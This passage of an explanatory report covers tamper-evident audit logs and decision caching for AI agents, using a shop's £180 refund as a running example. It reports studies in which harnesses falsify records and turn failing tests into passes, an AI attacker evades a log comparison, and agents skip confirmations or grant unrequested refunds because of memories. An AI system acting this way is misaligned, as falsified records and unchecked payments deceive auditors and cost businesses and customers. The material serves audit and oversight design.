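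The central rule, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is that high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

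Article 12 lists specific log contents for only one category, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. These requirements are fairly close to a decision record because they cover the input and the people responsible, but they omit the candidates the system rejected and the version of the model.

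Two other articles set how long logs must be kept. Providers must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (*Article 19*, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal). Deployers have the same minimum (*Article 26*, on the European Commission's site). Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control. If a shop rents its agent from a vendor that keeps the harness logs, the shop may have very little to retain, so its contract with the vendor matters.

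None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. It left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also allows the Commission to limit duties under Articles 12 and 19 for some products where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

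The Act does not explicitly require a record for each decision. It refers to "events", and an engineer could log tool calls and errors without listing the options open to the agent. A regulator might reasonably argue that nobody can monitor an agent's operation without knowing what it decided, but the text doesn't specify the level of detail. The three articles require a company to keep its logs for six months, but they don't require the logs to be immutable or tamper-evident.

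Technical standards may eventually settle some of this. Under the Act, a system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one as published, on quality management. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers a guide to record-keeping that it says is not binding. Companies should also check the legal claims in proposed formats. Sharif's draft still gives August 2026 as the starting date, and it cites Article 12(2) for a duty to follow recognised standards, but the adopted paragraph contains no such duty.

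The 2026 Singapore Consensus goes much further than the Act, though it is a statement by researchers and has no legal force. To meet its principle of auditability, it recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes, as well as the agent's reasoning, including how it broke down its goal and which plans it rejected. It also recommends that deployers protect the logs and make them tamper-evident, and that whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keep the agents' trails coherent.

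Most of the fields in the refund record follow from that list. The document also describes regulators as converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions, and it cites Article 12 as the most explicit example. But automatic recording is the only one of those three features that Article 12 clearly requires.

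## What makes a record immutable, and what that proves

The shop that paid the £180 refund also keeps the record of it, so an outsider needs a reason to believe that nobody has changed the record since 3 March. Vendors often call their logs "immutable", but people use that word for at least four different properties.

- *Append-only by convention* means that the software only ever adds entries, although a person with access to the file can still change them. Malo and Qiu (2026), in *PROJECTMEM*, describe a memory tool for coding agents that works this way, and they say openly that somebody could edit its plain-text log by hand.
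- *Write-once storage* refuses to overwrite what it holds. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, an earlier version of their 1999 design, give the examples of a recordable CD and a paper printout. Some cloud services offer a similar lock on stored files.
- *Tamper-evident* means that a later change is detectable, though nothing prevents it.
- *Tamper-proof* would mean that nobody can change or destroy the log at all. Cryptography cannot provide this. Schneier and Kelsey note that it can only guarantee the detection of a deletion.

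Tamper-evidence is the realistic goal for the shop, because ordinary software can provide it cheaply and an outsider can check it. But tampering will go undetected if nobody examines the log, as Crosby and Wallach (2009) point out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*.

### A chain of three refunds

Tamper-evidence depends on hashes, the short strings that the shop already uses to file its policy documents. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) used hashes to show when a document was written.

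They took the laboratory notebook as a model. Its pages are numbered and sewn in, and scientists leave none blank, so it is difficult to insert an entry later without leaving signs. Haber and Stornetta reproduced this by including data from the previous timestamp in each new one. Agent logs now use the same idea. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, link their agents' decisions with a formula that, for a record r_i, is

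`h_i = H(r_i || h_{i-1})`

H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the software joins the record to the previous hash before hashing the result. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value, such as a block of zeros.

Suppose the shop's log holds three refunds. The first is for £45 after 12 days, the second is the £180 refund after 41 days, and the third is for £60 after 8 days. Their hashes, invented here and cut to four characters, are 7c1e, 4b90 and e25d. For each record, an auditor recomputes the hash from the record and the previous stored hash, then compares the result with the hash stored beside the record.

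Now somebody at the shop changes "41 days" to "21 days" in the second record. The result depends on how much else they change.

| What the forger changes | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Last hash against an outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second record | Passes | Fails | Passes | Matches |
| The second record and its hash | Passes | Passes | Fails | Matches |
| The second record and the last two hashes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Differs |

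In the first row, the altered record gives a new hash, say 91af, which does not match the stored 4b90. The third check still passes because its inputs are unchanged. If the forger replaces 4b90 with 91af, the second check passes, but the third record no longer produces e25d. Each repair moves the mismatch to the next record, until the forger repairs the last one and no mismatch remains. An ordinary computer can repair a million records this way in seconds.

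The chain therefore catches accidents, careless edits and people who can change only part of the log. To catch the shop itself, the auditor needs a copy of e25d from somewhere the shop doesn't control.

### Merkle trees and signatures

To check a chain, the auditor has to process every record in it, including those of other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash, the root, remains. With four records A, B, C and D, the shop can prove that C is in the tree by handing over C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, hashes the result together with D's hash, hashes that together with the combined hash of A and B, and checks whether the final hash matches the root.

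Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Twenty 32-byte hashes, 640 bytes in total, are enough for 1,048,576 records. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) introduced trees to timestamping for this reason.

A log's root changes with every new entry. An auditor who holds last week's root and today's needs to know that both cover the same earlier entries. Crosby and Wallach designed a tree that can also prove this with a small number of hashes. On a log of 80 million events, their prototype used about 3 KB of data to prove that a given event was present, while a hash chain might need 800 MB.

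The shop can also sign the root. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A signed root stops the shop from disowning a log it has handed over, but if the shop holds its own key, it can still rewrite the log and sign the new root.

Schneier and Kelsey's method protects existing log entries from an intruder who seizes the machine and its key. After each entry, the machine replaces its key with a hash of that key and destroys the old one. Someone who breaks in at three o'clock gets the three o'clock key but cannot recover the earlier keys needed to forge the morning's entries. Entries written after the break-in are unprotected because the intruder controls what the machine writes. The method also does little against a company that sets out to deceive its auditor, because the company has controlled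 the machine from the beginning.

### Giving the latest hash to somebody else

To guard against a dishonest log owner, the latest hash or root should be stored where the owner cannot change it. Bayer and colleagues suggested publishing it in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists current options, including trusted timestamping services and public append-only logs like the one that records website certificates. Roy and Singh use a public blockchain. The shop needs only an outside party that it can't persuade to alter an old entry, so a blockchain isn't necessary. That party learns nothing about the customers because it sees only a hash.

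This works particularly well for records that look harmless when the shop writes them. Haber and Stornetta call a document "tamper-unpredictable" if nobody had the knowledge or motive to falsify it until long after it was created. The £180 refund was one of many on 3 March, and by the time the compliance officer asked about it three weeks later, the shop would already have published the hash.

If somebody finds a way to produce two texts with the same hash, every old timestamp that relies on that hash function becomes doubtful. The owner of the records can prevent this by timestamping them again with a better function before the old one fails. The new timestamp has to cover both the document and its old certificate. If it covered only the certificate, a forger might attach that certificate to a different document. Bayer and colleagues corrected the 1991 paper on this point.

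### From "immutable" to "true"

"The log is immutable, so it is true" is a tempting argument, but it needs four premises:

1. The shop did not rebuild the log before handing it over.
2. The log runs to the latest entry.
3. The log contains every decision.
4. Each entry was correct when the harness wrote it.

A hash chain that passes all its checks establishes none of them. It shows only that the entries in the auditor's copy fit together.

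### Rebuilt and shortened logs

The last row of the forgery table covers a rebuilt log. The documentation of *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens genetic designs made by AI agents, describes this weakness. The same administrators control its log and its verifier, so its chain detects accidental changes and tampering by outsiders, but not a rewrite by the administrators.

Cutting off the end of a log is even easier, since the first 900 entries of a valid 1,000-entry chain are also a valid chain. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack and consider it realistic, because an intruder wants to remove the entries from just before the break-in. They showed that Schneier and Kelsey's design was vulnerable to it. Their own design combines the signatures of all the entries into one, so that an intruder can't produce a valid signature for a shorter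 log. This again protects an honest owner against an intruder, but a dishonest owner could have kept the earlier signatures and used one to validate a shorter log.

A simpler remedy for both attacks is for the shop to deposit the number of entries and the latest hash with an outside witness from time to time. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the open-source logging package of that name relies on such a witness. The package's developer, Brian Kuan, plans to fund the work by selling a witness service, so he has an interest in the argument for an outside witness. The argument is still right, because a witness that the shop runs itself would prove nothing to a customer.

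Even with this remedy, the shop can rewrite a record until the next deposit. If it deposits a hash at midnight, it has almost ten hours to rewrite the record of the 14:02 refund. Hourly deposits would cut that to less than an hour.

The shop could also keep two versions of the log, each valid on its own, and show each to different people. Crosby and Wallach therefore require either that auditors compare the hashes they have received or that the log's owner publish each hash where everyone sees the same one.

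### Missing decisions

A witness cannot help with a decision that never entered the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof of this that carries over easily to the shop.

In one example, the log for March contains three refunds, all within policy. Those may have been the only refunds, or the agent may also have paid a fourth that broke the policy and that the harness did not record. The entries, hashes, signatures and deposits would be identical in either case, so an auditor who reads only the log cannot tell whether every refund followed the policy.

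Showing that the agent broke the policy is easier than showing that it always followed it, because a single authenticated payment outside the policy is enough. If the policy requires an approval for each payment, Zhao adds, the auditor must also know that the list of approvals is complete, because a missing approval may have been given and then lost.

Some designers say they do not address omissions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident log for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. The system protects the events that reach it but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it.

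The best remedy is to record at points the agent has to pass through to act. *HANSARD* (2026), an architecture for investigating systems of several agents, places recorders at five such points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation. Each recorder numbers the events on its own channel, so a jump from 17 to 19 reveals a missing entry. The numbers have to come from something other than the harness, because a harness that leaves out an event can number the rest without a gap. The shop could use the payment provider's reference numbers.

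A recorder covers only the channel it is attached to. If an employee issues a refund on the payment provider's website, the recorder on the agent's tool calls will miss it, and its numbering will show no gap. Zhao describes a related case in which an agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Someone still has to find out who sent the extra email, because the gateway's list shows only that it was sent.

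### Who should write the log

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain reveals false entries written by the harness itself. The study added a chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent. It made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because the harness had computed the hashes from its own false entries.

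A harness can also lose entries even when no one intends to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends three together, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found gaps caused by such rejections in 19 of 28 unmodified runs, though each record looked complete.

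Careful reading does not make up for this. The researchers made one small change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether anybody had altered them. One of the better AI readers flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%.

Comparing the record with a second account worked much better. Dai and colleagues placed one recorder between the harness and the model, and another in the environment where the agent's commands ran. Anything that appeared only in the recorders' ledger had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything that appeared only in the harness's record had been invented or rewritten. The comparison used rules fixed before the runs and found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records, though it found real dropped calls in 15 of them.

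An AI attacker that knew the rules got past the comparison in all 35 attempts by repeating a genuine sentence from the same record. The researchers then fixed this with a one-line change. The runs were also all coding tasks of seven minutes or less, but the difference between a second account and a careful reader is so large that it probably holds for other work.

If the shop runs both recorders, it can falsify both. The model's provider may have a copy that the shop can't alter. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched the outside ledger exactly. Such copies would be valuable in the refund case because they contain the model's request and the prompt, including the account note. They also cover refusals and escalations, which never reach the payment provider. An auditor can use them only if the provider stores them and the shop agrees to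 release them.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz similarly write that an agent that records itself can produce useful data but cannot, on its own, give a third party a record that nobody can later disown. They allow the agent's host to do the recording, provided that there is also an independent recorder or the host registers its records with a public log. The independent recorder is the stronger safeguard, because a public log protects from change only the entries that the host chooses to send.

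The harness should still write the decision record, but the payment provider or a gateway should keep an independent record of what the agent did so that the auditor can compare the two.

### When both records are wrong

Two records can agree and still be false if they share a source. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed failing software test results to passing ones before either the model or the record received them. The ledger of model calls then contained the same false results. Only the recorder in the environment exposed the change, by logging the test program's exit code, which showed a failure in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change.

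In the shop, the harness might give the model a figure of 21 days since delivery when the true figure is 41. The decision record and the model provider's copy would both contain 21, and the refund would look correct. The auditor would need the courier's delivery record to find the error. If the courier entered the wrong date, no log of the agent's run would reveal it.

Approvals raise the same problem. A harness may record that a supervisor clicked "approve", but that entry is only the harness's own account. Zhao recommends that a separate authorisation server record the approval and tie it to the exact action. For the shop, the server would tie the approval to the order number and the £180.

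Another partial remedy is attestation. Kuehlewind and Birkholz attach to a record evidence about the software environment that produced it. This can show that the shop was running the approved version of its harness, but not that the order database was right. Wang and colleagues note more generally that correctness is independent of protection against alteration, so an attested trace may still contain a mistaken link between evidence and decision. It may also preserve a false reason given by the model.

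### Which model produced the output

The shop's record names a model version, but the shop usually knows only what its supplier advertised. A supplier can save money by running a smaller model or a compressed copy. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published model. An auditor who blames the named model for a bad refund might therefore be blaming the wrong model.

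Rerunning the prompt and comparing the answers is not a reliable check. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which the same model, at temperature zero, gave 80 different outputs to the same prompt over 1,000 attempts. *DiFR* offers a way to verify outputs despite this variation, using the output tokens themselves as evidence. The method adds no work for the provider, but the checker needs a trusted copy of the model, so a customer who rents a closed model cannot use it.

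Outsiders can also test a service using only the text it produces. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports how well a simple text classifier could tell compressed versions of a model from the original. The classifier scored at least 0.99 for a model with 70 billion parameters, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did no better than chance for a model with 8 billion parameters, so the paper proposes a more specialised test. Any such test describes the service in general, though, and can't show which model answered a particular request.

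For that, the provider would have to supply a proof with each answer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary computer, using the request, the response and the model's published identifier, while the model stays secret. The proof would show that the provider has a valid computation leading from the request to the response, but not which machine ran it. Checking the proof would also expose a harness that had altered the model's reply. It would not show that the facts in the prompt were true or that the refund was justified.

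### How often agent systems protect their traces

Few agent systems are reported to have any of these protections. Wang and colleagues grade traces as logged, tamper-evident or attested, and they call this attribute the least developed in the work they reviewed. None of the tracing systems they compared is reported to be tamper-evident or attested, so the operator of a system that works as described could edit, shorten or reorder the logs afterwards. That is acceptable for debugging, where the same team writes and reads the trace, but not for an audit.

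The survey covers what papers report, so a system might have protections that its description leaves out. The survey selected works by following citations from a starting set and does not claim to be complete.

Dai and colleagues provide more direct evidence from the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three had an append-only log written by the framework, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen had nothing comparable. An AI model made these judgments, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16, giving partial credit in the remaining case. No person checked the judgments on this property, but the finding is consistent with the survey's.

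Newer tools such as halo-record do offer hash chains. Kuan told Zorz that halo-record's adopters so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

### Erasing personal data from a permanent record

European and British data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. A company can keep data it needs to defend a legal claim, for example, so the shop may not have to erase the refund record as soon as the customer asks. But the shop can't keep the customer's messages and account note forever just because they are part of a hash chain.

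If the shop deletes a whole record, the chain breaks at that point. The usual solution is to chain only the decision and a hash of the content, much as Sharif's format does, and to keep the content in separate encrypted storage. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a permission service for agents, works this way. When the retention period ends, it clears the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry recording the erasure. The chain still verifies because its hashes don't depend on the encrypted copy.

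Another option is to encrypt the data and later destroy the key. Schneier and Kelsey compute their chain from encrypted entries, so someone can verify the chain without being able to read the entries. A shop could adapt this by encrypting each customer's data under a separate key and destroying that key when the data has to be erased. The encrypted text would remain, so the chain could still be verified, but nobody could read the content. The shop would have to destroy every copy of the key, including backups.

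A hash can reveal predictable content. Suppose an entry contains a hash of just the refund amount and the number of days since delivery. Amounts up to £500 and periods up to a year give about 18 million combinations, and a laptop could hash them all in under a minute to find the one that matches. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it, then deleting that value when it deletes the content.

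Erasure can also be abused, since a shop could delete an embarrassing record and claim it did so for privacy. Crosby and Wallach describe a log whose owner can delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that no others were deleted. An auditor could then confirm that the shop erased only records past their retention date.

No technique restores what the shop has properly erased. Wang and colleagues observe that keeping less data conflicts with detecting tampering, because the material removed may be what a verifier would want to check. After an erasure, the officer could still establish that the agent requested a £180 refund under version 7 of the policy, but not what the account note contained about the customer. The shop should therefore keep the content for at least as long as it expects complaints about the decision.

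## Trace memoisation: reusing a recorded decision

Once the shop has a record of the £180 refund, its harness can use that record to decide later cases without calling the model. If another long-standing customer returns a £180 order after 41 days, the harness could look up the agent's earlier decision and repeat it. This saves time and money, and some vendors say it also makes agents consistent.

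Programmers call the general technique memoisation. *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning* (Michie, 1968) presented it as a simple form of rote learning for computers. The first time a program needs the factorial of 20, it does the multiplication and stores the answer in a table under the key "20". The next time, it finds the key and returns the stored answer. Finding the key is called a hit, and not finding it is called a miss. The program has to remove or stop using any stored answer that is no longer valid, which is called invalidation.

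Memoisation is safe when a function always gives the same result for the same inputs and has no side effects. An agent's refund decision meets neither condition, because the model samples its output and the refund moves money.

*Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012), a paper on a programming language for probability models, shows why the first condition matters. Memoising a deterministic function only makes it faster, but memoising a random one changes what the program does. For example, two flips of a fair coin agree with probability 0.5, but if a programmer memoises the flip, they always agree because the second call returns the stored result of the first.

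The second condition is easier to deal with. The harness can store the choice to refund but still run the permission check and send the payment each time. If it also reused the payment confirmation, the second customer would get a confirmation but no refund.

For agents, trace memoisation is most usefully defined as storing a decision under a key computed from its inputs, so that the same inputs return the stored decision without a new model call. The term is not yet settled in this context. *The dynamic trace memoization reuse technique* (Da Costa, França and Filho, 2000) describes a way for a processor to skip repeated sequences of instructions, which made a set of test programs 9.3% faster on average. *Dynamic Tracing* applies the idea to parallel programs by recording which tasks depend on which and replaying that analysis later.

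### Computing a key for the refund

The safest key is a hash of the whole prompt. But the refund prompt contains an order number, a customer's name and several dates, so no other customer's case would ever match it. Such a key is mainly useful for rebuilding an old run. To reuse the decision for other customers, a programmer has to choose which facts count, for example:

`key = H(£180, 41 days, long-standing customer, no fault reported)`

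Suppose the shop does this, and on 10 March it issues version 8 of its returns policy, which requires a supervisor to approve any refund after day 30. The keys below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Date | Case | Policy in force | Key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | £180, 41 days, long-standing customer | Version 7 | b7d2 | Miss: the model chooses a refund and the harness stores it |
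| 5 March | Another customer, same facts | Version 7 | b7d2 | Hit: the harness refunds without calling the model |
| 6 March | £180, 42 days, long-standing customer | Version 7 | 0e9a | Miss: the model decides afresh |
| 12 March | A further customer, same facts as 3 March | Version 8 | b7d2 | False hit: the harness refunds without a supervisor's approval |

The false hit on 12 March happens because the programmer left the policy out of the key. If the key had included a hash of the policy text, the new version would have produced a different key and the case would have gone to the model.

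The model version, the agent's instructions, the available tools and the payment limit can also change the decision, so they belong in the key. But each added field makes hits rarer. Other conditions are hard to express as a property of one case. A manager might allow an occasional exception for a good customer, but not fifty in a week, and a key that describes only the current return cannot distinguish the first exception from the fiftieth.

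An exact key is also limited because it treats a one-day difference like any other, as the 6 March case shows. The programmer could group the days into bands, such as 31 to 45, but would then be deciding that differences within a band don't matter. The free text of the account note also has to be reduced to "long-standing customer", and a model doing this may produce different keys from the same note.

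### Four things an agent can reuse

Products described as agent caches or agent memory reuse at least four different things:

- *An exact model response.* The harness returns what the model wrote last time for the same input. A looser version, semantic caching, also accepts inputs with a similar meaning. That is risky for the shop, because a question about a return after 29 days looks very like one about a return after 41 days, but the policy treats them differently.
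- *A tool result.* The harness returns a stored copy of the order record instead of querying the order system. The model still makes the decision.
- *A plan.* The harness retrieves a list of steps that worked on a similar task, and a model adapts it to the new one.
- *A precedent.* The harness finds records of similar past decisions and adds them to the prompt. The model reads them and decides.

Strictly, only reusing a recorded response counts as trace memoisation, because the model then plays no part in the decision. Model providers also sell "prompt caching", which stores the model's internal calculations for text it has already processed. This makes the next response cheaper, but the model still generates it from scratch, so no decision is reused.

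### What plan and tool caches save

In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) built a cache for agents in which one model plans and another carries out the steps. A small model first reduces the request to a keyword, such as "mean calculation". If the cache has a plan under exactly that keyword, a small model adapts it. Otherwise a large, expensive model writes a new plan. If that run succeeds, the system removes names and numbers from the plan and stores the rest as a template.

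On average across the tests, this reduced costs by 50.31% and latency by 27.28%, and kept 96.61% of the accuracy of always using the large model. The trade-off is clearer on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company accounts. As the cache grew from one entry to 100, the hit rate rose from 2% to 46% and the cost fell from $3.97 to $1.86, but accuracy fell from 92% to 85.5%. Allowing similar keywords to match raised the hit rate further; at the loosest setting, it reached 64% and accuracy fell to 77%. The models in these tests are now old, but looser matching would probably carry the same risk with newer ones.

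A plan template is safer to share between customers than a decision, because the shop's template would leave out the £180 and the 41 days, and the agent would look up those details each time. But a template made from the original run would still pass on a questionable choice, which is to look in the customer's account before deciding on any late return.

Caching tool results is a more modest idea. *Tool Cache Agent*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into those that read data and those that change it. For each tool that reads data, the model decides whether the harness may store results and for how long. For each tool that changes data, it lists the stored results that a call makes out of date. For example, deleting an order removes the stored copy of its details.

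The time saved depends on how often an agent repeats itself. The largest speed-up was 1.69-fold, but on a set of questions with few repeated searches it was at most 1.06-fold. In a test on 582 recorded tool calls from a simulated shop, the system returned 35 wrong results without the invalidation rules and six with them.

The six errors came from hidden dependencies. One tool changed the items in an order and also updated the customer's details, but its arguments did not include a customer number, so no rule removed the stored customer record. The same problem could occur if an employee issued a refund on the payment provider's website. The agent would not have called a tool, so nothing would remove the stored order record, and the agent might refund the customer again.

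### Refusing to reuse a stale trace

*MemTrace* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a better way to handle stale records. The system is for coding agents that work on long tasks and have to drop old material from their prompts and retrieve it later. If an agent's tests pass and the agent then edits the code, the record of the pass is still accurate, but it no longer shows that the code works.

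MemTrace therefore seals each completed piece of work as a trace and never changes it. The trace contains the evidence, the state of the code at the time, and the files, functions and tests involved. If the agent later corrects something, the system writes a new trace and links it to the old one. Before it reuses a trace, it checks two conditions:

1. The files and other conditions that the evidence depended on still match the current code.
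2. No later trace has explicitly replaced this one.

The system can reuse a trace even if the trace is old or the rest of the code has changed. But if the system cannot verify a condition, it does not reuse the trace automatically, and the agent reads the file or runs the test again.

Xu and colleagues found that staleness is common. Of 9,226 traces tied to particular files, 57.0% had at least one of those files change later in the task. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the full system solved 56.6%, compared with 35.4% for the same agent without it. A version that stored traces but searched them as a flat list solved only 32.1%, so storing traces alone did not help there. On another benchmark, the flat list did almost as well as the full system. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the staleness check, because the flat version also lacked the links that help an agent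 find the right trace.

The same design would suit the shop. The refund record from 3 March would list version 7 of the policy among its conditions. On 12 March the harness would compare that with version 8, find a difference and send the case to the model. The old record would stay in the log unchanged, so the harness can invalidate a decision without altering its record. The check still depends on somebody listing the right conditions.

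### Measured harm from reused memories

Several studies have measured what happens when agents rely on memories that don't fit the new case. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a true memory can mislead an agent. In the experiments, a user asked an agent to stop seeking confirmation during a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old file, and the agent wrote a note about this for later sessions. The researchers then gave it unrelated high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a payment goes, in which it should have asked the user or run a check first.

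Two Claude models acted unsafely in fewer than 1% of runs without the notes and in 35% to 81% of runs with them, depending on the model and the type of task. In a separate rating of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. A user's remark about one clean-up, "No need to check with me", became a standing rule.

This is the same mistake as leaving the policy out of the key, since in both cases the agent keeps the action but loses the conditions that justified it. Keeping the full transcript instead of a note usually reduced the harm, but unsafe actions still occurred in 10% to 60% of runs. The breadth of a note did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely, so an auditor cannot judge the risk just by reading the notes.

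Refunds are particularly risky because customers like them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a service agent that learns from its memory that refunds earn good ratings and starts offering them to customers who haven't asked. The researchers wrote 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time copied the actions that had been rated well, against the interests of the user or the business. The histories were designed to encourage this behaviour, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

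In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) also planted misleading memories and saved each of the agent's responses as a new memory for the next round. On tasks involving tools, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe responses rose from 81.9% in the first round to 91.6% in the third. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt made little difference by then. The rise suggests that an agent's own mistakes can reinforce one another once they enter its memory.

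*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more balanced picture because it tested memories from ordinary runs. Every memory system tested raised the agent's average score across eight sets of tasks. But on simulated retail customer service, the set closest to the shop's work, four of the five systems scored slightly below the agent with no memory. Most of those differences were within the normal variation between trials.

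They also collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. An AI judge traced 52% of these failures to a memory the agent had followed, most often one that was wrong. The others had no clear link to memory, and ordinary variation could explain them. An agent rerun without memory failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before.

Their own system links each stored lesson to the run it came from, so the agent can check the lesson before following it. With the same lessons, adding the links reduced the number of failures caused by wrong lessons or lessons applied outside their scope from 26 to 13. This is good evidence for keeping the full trace behind any decision an agent may reuse.

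### Does reuse make an agent consistent?

Stegeman argues that a recorded decision can be reused. When the next refund request with the same parameters arrives, the agent retrieves the earlier trace as a precedent and gives the same answer. This is appealing because two customers with identical cases should not get different answers by chance. People can also review the precedents so that the agent doesn't repeat mistakes.

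The claim is too strong for retrieved precedents, because a precedent only adds text to the prompt and the model still samples its answer. Stegeman's sample code also searches for past cases with the phrase "Handle refund request", which contains neither the amount nor the number of days, so the search could return almost any refund. Another part of the sample marks a run as a success as soon as the agent approves the refund, before anyone could know whether the approval was right.

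With strict memoisation, identical cases do get identical answers, but this shows nothing about the model. Suppose, as before, that the model would refund with probability 70% and escalate with probability 25%, which leaves 5% for a refusal. Two separate calls on the same facts would agree with probability

`0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.555`

With a stored decision, repeated runs agree every time, although the model is as variable as before. If the log shows 100 identical refunds served this way, the model made one decision and the harness looked it up 99 times. An auditor who counted them as 100 separate decisions would greatly overestimate the model's consistency.

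Reuse does not make the decisions more accurate either. If escalation is the right answer, the model gets an average of 75 cases in 100 wrong, with or without the store. Errors are spread across the customers without the store, but reusing one decision gives the shop a 25% chance of handling all 100 cases correctly and a 75% chance of handling them all wrongly.

Storing decisions can make some unfairness permanent. Suppose the same probabilities apply on day 40 and day 41, and each day has its own key. The two stored decisions then have a 44.5% chance of differing. If they do, the shop might refund every order returned after 41 days and refuse every similar order returned after 40. Without stored decisions, two such customers could still get different answers, but the shop would not systematically favour the later return.

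However, an organisation may want this kind of precedent. Courts follow earlier rulings partly so that people can predict how a court will treat them, and a shop may prefer a slightly generous rule to an unpredictable one. A mistake in a single stored decision is also easier to fix than one scattered through thousands of separate decisions.

This is a good defence of reuse if someone with authority has approved the decision. Otherwise the precedent is whatever the model happened to sample first. The shop could send the first case under each new key to staff and store their answer. These answers would then form a rule book built case by case, and the consistency would come from the shop's rules, not from the agent. If staff kept approving refunds for loyal customers up to day 45, it would be simpler to put that in the policy, where customers could read it.

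The shop can still monitor the model. Goodman and colleagues describe a form of memoisation that sometimes returns a stored value and sometimes computes a new one. Similarly, the harness could also send one hit in twenty to the model and record its answer, while still giving the customer the stored decision. If the model's answers began to differ from the stored decisions, staff would know to review the precedent.

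### What to record when a decision comes from the store

A reused decision needs its own decision record, and an auditor must be able to tell from it that the model did not make a new decision. For the refund on 5 March, the record might contain the following.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source of the decision | Stored decision, no model call |
| Original record | Record 4 of run 7731, with its hash |
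| Key | b7d2, with the four facts that produced it |
| Match | Exact |
| Current inputs | This customer's order record and account note, and the policy now in force |
| Validity check | Versions of the policy, instructions, model and payment limit on 3 and 5 March, with the result of the comparison |
| Approval | Who approved the decision for reuse, and until when |
| Live steps | The permission check and payment result for this refund |

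The harness no longer needs the current inputs once it has a key, so they are easy to leave out. But the refunds of 5 and 12 March have the same key, and an officer can tell that the later one is a false hit only by seeing that version 8 of the policy was in force.

If the officer concludes that the 3 March refund was a mistake, the shop can also use the links to the original record to list every later refund that reused that decision, and then decide what to do about them.

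Other kinds of reuse need a few more details. For an adapted plan, the record should name the model that wrote the plan and the model that adapted it, since the second is often smaller and less capable. For a precedent, the record should include the search that found the earlier decision. For a cached tool result, it should include the time of the original lookup, because an hour-old order record may be wrong.

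The store also needs protection, because anyone who can edit a stored decision can change future refunds without touching the agent. The harness can guard against this by storing only a reference to the sealed record and checking the record's hash before each reuse. When the shop erases the first customer's data, it may no longer be able to show why the agent made the original decision. It should then stop reusing that decision, or have someone approve it again on grounds that don't depend on the erased data.

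## Replaying a run and changing one decision

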